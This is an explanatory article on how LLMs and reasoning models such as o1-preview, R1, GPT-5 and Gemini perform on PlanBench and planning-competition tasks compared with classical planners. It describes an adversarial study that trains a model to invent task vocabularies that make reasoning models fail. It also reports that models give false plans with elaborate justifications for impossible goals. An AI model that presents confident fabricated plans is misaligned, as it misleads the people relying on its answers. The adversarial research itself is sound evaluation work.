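R1 had the same weakness as o1-preview, but somewhat more severely. It solved almost all the problems described with coloured blocks but failed about three quarters of those described with random strings. A large gap between familiar and disguised wording was therefore not unique to OpenAI's training.

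R1's 53.6% on the long problems is hard to interpret because the leaderboard page does not make clear whether R1 had a verifier's help. The leaderboard takes its results for these problems from a folder of experiments in which the group sent criticism back to the model, but o1-preview's 23.6% is its score without a verifier, while o1-mini's 10% is its score with one. If R1 had no verifier, it improved on o1-preview's 23.6%, but if it had one, the fair comparison is with o1-preview's 98.2%, and R1 did much worse.

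## The authors' verdict on o1 and how later models bear on it

The o1 results made the group change part of its position. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) still described LLMs as approximate retrievers, which piece together answers from remembered text, but wrote that o1 "seems to have been trained to be an approximate reasoner". They believed it added something like deliberate, System 2 thinking to an ordinary LLM, and they called its scores the first real progress on the disguised problems. In the abstract of the September note, Valmeekam and colleagues also called o1's performance "a quantum improvement on the benchmark".

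But after testing o1-preview on longer problems and on problems with no solution, the group concluded that its gains were neither general nor robust. The group also maintained its earlier claims that approximate retrieval alone cannot solve planning reliably, and that anyone who needs a correct plan has to run the model's answer through a verifier. On this view, o1-preview's answers were still guesses, though much better ones than an LLM's.

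"Not robust" is easy to defend, because o1-preview's accuracy fell so far on long and disguised problems. "Not general" is more doubtful, and "uneven" would have been fairer, because the o1 models beat earlier LLMs in most of the domains the group tried. LLaMA 3.1 405B solved none of the Sokoban problems, and GPT-4 had solved 16% of the older graph-colouring problems, against o1-mini's 96%. The clearest exception was trip planning, where o1-preview's 4% was below an earlier result from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

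Valmeekam and colleagues did not say what a model would have to do to count as an approximate reasoner, so no score could confirm or refute the label. The label mainly describes a model that solves many problems it could not have remembered and gets many others wrong.

### How o1 might work

OpenAI had disclosed little about o1 beyond the fact that it was trained by reinforcement learning to use a private chain of thought. It also warned users that they could lose access if they tried to extract the hidden text. In an appendix, the group guessed at how o1 works by analogy with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's top Go players. AlphaGo learned from practice games how promising each move was, and during a game it explored possible continuations before choosing one.

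To carry this over to text, a designer has to decide what counts as a move and what counts as winning. The group's guess was as follows:

1. A move is a stretch of chain of thought that the model generates.
2. The model wins if it reaches the right answer to a training problem whose solution is already known. Outside solvers could supply such problems in bulk.
3. Over many problems, reinforcement learning teaches the model which moves tend to end in a right answer.
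4. When a user asks a question, the model may try several lines of thought on it and revise its estimates before settling on one.

Valmeekam and colleagues called all this speculation. They said they could not check it and that their test results did not depend on it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued against the fourth step in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (Interconnects, 2024). He had at first assumed that o1 did some search at answer time, because of how OpenAI and its staff talked about the model. He then explained how OpenAI could have built it without such search. The company could reward the model for correct final answers, have other models correct some of its failed attempts, and keep training for a long time. The finished model would then write one long chain of thought that included any failed approaches, corrections and restarts.

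OpenAI's chart of accuracy rising with the time spent on each answer was a problem for this theory, because it seems to imply that the company could set the amount of thinking. Lambert replied that OpenAI could have sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. He also had some evidence from training a model called Tulu 3. When his team rewarded only final answers and let the training run unusually long, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer, even though no one had built a search procedure to produce them.

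The PlanBench results fit Lambert's account slightly better. A model that searched through possible plans would probably have used more reasoning tokens when there were more states to examine, but o1-preview's token use did not follow the number of states. This is weak evidence, though, because the group noted that the billed tokens may have covered only the line of thought the model finally chose.

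DeepSeek R1 is more informative because DeepSeek published its method. R1 writes a single sequence of text, and its training rewarded correct final answers. It came fairly close to o1-preview on the original 600 problems and their Mystery versions, which shows that a model can reach roughly that level without search at answer time, though it does not prove that OpenAI used the same approach.

### "Compiling reasoning into retrieval"

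By April 2025, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam had a more detailed explanation than the one in their September note. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025) uses R1 as its main example and starts with how DeepSeek trained it. The model generates several answers to a question, a program checks which final answers are right, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text that led to the right ones. This is close to the group's own LLM-Modulo loop, except that the verifier runs during training instead of when a user asks a question. After enough rounds, the model produces good guesses without a verifier. The paper calls this "compiling reasoning into retrieval".

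If this account is right, the original LLM has to get some answers right by itself, or the training has nothing to reward. The trained model should also lose accuracy on problems larger than those it trained on, until its developer repeats the process with larger ones. o1-preview's poor results on long problems are consistent with that, but they could have other causes, such as a cap on its reasoning. The theory is hard to refute while companies keep their training problems secret, because if a later model handles very long plans, a defender can suppose that it trained on long plans.

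Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that the intermediate text records reasoning. They tested small models that other researchers had trained to imitate search algorithms step by step. A program can check every step these models write. A significant fraction of the steps were invalid, and sometimes the model reached the right answer anyway. R1's text is too long and too loosely structured to check this way, so its "hmm" and "aha" are not good evidence of careful thought.

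This position is more cautious than the group's position in 2024. The October paper had called o1 "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". Six months later, the same authors stressed that R1 has the same architecture as any other LLM and generates each word in the same way, and they left open whether such models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. They returned to their AlphaGo idea as a proposal for future research, in which a second model would learn to write whatever intermediate text raised accuracy, readable or not. They noted that they had originally speculated that o1 worked this way.

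Kambhampati has continued to discuss these themes. In the podcast interview *Reasoning Models and Planning*, he and the hosts discussed whether reinforcement learning produces reasoning or case-based retrieval, which adapts solutions to similar past problems. His invited talk at a planning workshop in July, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* (Kambhampati, 2026), covered the same two subjects as the 2025 article.

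### Fast progress or persistent brittleness

People who forecast AI progress had treated LLMs' difficulty with Blocksworld as a sign of a deeper limit. A June 2024 post on the forum LessWrong argued that if LLMs cannot reason about unfamiliar problems, building larger ones will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and AGI is probably further away. Its November follow-up, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, revised that argument, mostly because of o1-preview's Mystery Blocksworld score. It raised from 65% to 80% the probability that current methods, with added tools, would lead to AI capable of original AI research.

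The post also addressed the objection that o1-preview used far more computation per answer than the earlier LLMs it was compared with. The author replied that the question was whether such models could reason generally at all, and that companies would happily pay more for better answers to important problems.

One commenter had not expected so large an improvement on Mystery Blocksworld but still doubted that it pointed to AGI. The commenter argued that people had invented the language the models reason in, stated the problem neatly and arranged for the output to have some effect. A system that had to deal with the world directly might need abilities that block puzzles don't test. The author replied that predictions about what LLMs would never do had repeatedly failed. Both points are reasonable. PlanBench can show that LLMs have overcome one supposed limit, but it contains only problems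 with complete, explicit rules.

The same post accused the group of moving the goalposts in the September note. The accusation has some merit, because putting o1 in a new category let the group report a large success and keep "LLMs still can't plan" in the title. But OpenAI had also presented o1 as a new kind of model, and the group tested it within days and reported the improvement prominently. The 2025 article makes the category harder to defend, though. If R1 is an LLM with additional training, then LLMs can learn to solve a good share of the Mystery problems, and the original claim applies only to LLMs without that training.

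Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, takes the other view. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he connected the failures of reasoning models to neural networks' trouble extrapolating beyond their training data, a weakness he had written about since the late 1990s. He credited Kambhampati with having argued for years that chains of thought are less than they seem.

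Later results have made it harder to choose between these readings. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus recalls that Apple researchers reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models on surprisingly simple tasks. Soon afterwards, such models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics on the first attempt. Failures on simple puzzles have therefore been a poor guide to what the models can do elsewhere.

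### Newer models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) have since tested newer models on much larger problems in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, whereas the Kambhampati group's long problems for o1-preview had at most 20. The other domains include Sokoban, a lift that carries up to 470 passengers, and planetary rovers.

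Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the problem in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. A validator checked every plan. For the disguised version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings.

They released a revised version in 2026, titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, with newer Gemini models and stronger planners. The table combines results from both versions. LAMA, an established classical planner, ran for up to 30 minutes per task.

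| Solver | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | unaffected |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner when the names were familiar. When random strings replaced the names, it solved 14 fewer tasks than before and finished three behind the planner. That was a drop of about 6%, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for R1. On the Arizona group's much smaller Blocksworld problems, o1-preview's drop had been 62%.

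GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks overall, but their results differed widely by domain. GPT-5 solved a combined 50 more tasks than LAMA in Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate). In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. Spanner probably suits a solver that can find a general rule, since picking up every spanner on the way to the gate always works. In Blocksworld, GPT-5 solved 21 of the 45 tasks with ordinary names and 12 when the names were disguised.

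Several of the models' valid plans had more than 500 actions, which suggests a large improvement in reliability. If errors are independent, a model with at least a one-in-ten chance of getting 500 actions right errs on at most about one action in 217. o1-preview solved 23.6% of problems with plans of 20 to 40 actions, which corresponds to an error on roughly one action in 20. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because some long plans are repetitive, as when a lift delivers hundreds of passengers one after another.

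A model that scores well on disguised tasks may have recognised the domain instead of working from the rules alone. Corrêa and colleagues found that models recognised some of the domains despite the random strings. A model that notices it is dealing with blocks, or with lorries and packages, can use strategies it already knows. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) raises a similar worry about ordinary Blocksworld. Summaries of a model's reasoning suggested that it relied on prior knowledge that the blocks formed towers, instead of working this out from the facts in the prompt, so the researchers reformulated the problems. Recognising a disguised domain still takes some ability, because a model can identify it only from the structure of its rules.

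Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 of 45 tasks in disguised Blocksworld and 21 of 45 in the ordinary version. With only one attempt at each task and so few tasks, the difference could be chance. But across all the domains, the model used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, so the extra reasoning may have made up for the missing clues.

Planners are still far cheaper to run than language models. LAMA needed one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, while Corrêa and colleagues estimate that R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100. If that covers both versions of the tasks, each task cost 14 cents, about a third of what the Arizona group paid per problem to test o1-preview on much easier problems.

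### Names chosen to cause failure

Some names can be harder for a model to handle than random strings. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make a reasoning model fail. In each round, the small model proposed several vocabularies for a planning task, and a DeepSeek model tried to solve the renamed task. The small model received a reward when the plan was wrong and a further reward for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. The rules stayed the same, and a solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution.

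Obadinma and Zhu then tried the vocabularies on DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in one attempt.

| Model and task | Original names | Random English words | Adversarial names |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, unlocking a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| o4-mini, unlocking a door | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 40% |

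Their headline figure, a drop of over 70%, matches the door task, in which an agent only has to fetch a key and open a lock. The Blocksworld drops were smaller, at 63% for R1 and 57% for o4-mini. Adversarial names hurt o4-mini's Blocksworld performance hardly more than random English words did, so most of its drop came from ordinary renaming.

The models could usually work out what the names meant. When Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to translate the disguised terms into sensible ones, it recovered most of them, and it planned well once it had the translation. It seems to struggle with interpreting strange names and planning at the same time. GPT-4 had solved only 10% of the Mystery problems even with the translation in the prompt. Feedback from a verifier raised R1's score on the adversarial Blocksworld tasks from 33% to 76% within three rounds, but o4-mini improved only from 40% to 44%.

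These results are compatible with Gemini 3.1 Pro performing only slightly worse when names are replaced with random strings. Corrêa and colleagues tested models on a typical meaningless vocabulary, while Obadinma and Zhu searched for the most harmful one they could find. R1 and o4-mini are also older than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may be less affected by such names. Still, the models' performance depends to some degree on wording, unlike that of classical planners.

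### Unsolvable problems since o1-preview

No one appears to have published a retest of unsolvable planning problems on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026. Kambhampati and colleagues repeated in 2025 that reasoning models produce false plans for impossible goals, along with elaborate justifications, but gave no new figures. Neither Corrêa and colleagues nor Obadinma and Zhu gave models unsolvable problems.

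The closest evidence comes from the 2026 study in which models recognised fewer than 10% of unsolvable tasks, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately used models without reasoning training and caution that reasoning models may behave differently. When the models could not interact with a simulated environment, more than half of their correct answers came from a single task, in which a robot had no free gripper and so could never pick anything up. The models seldom noticed less obvious obstacles. Newer systems may plan better and still fail to recognise unsolvable tasks, since the researchers also cite a report that reasoning training can make models less willing to decline unanswerable questions.
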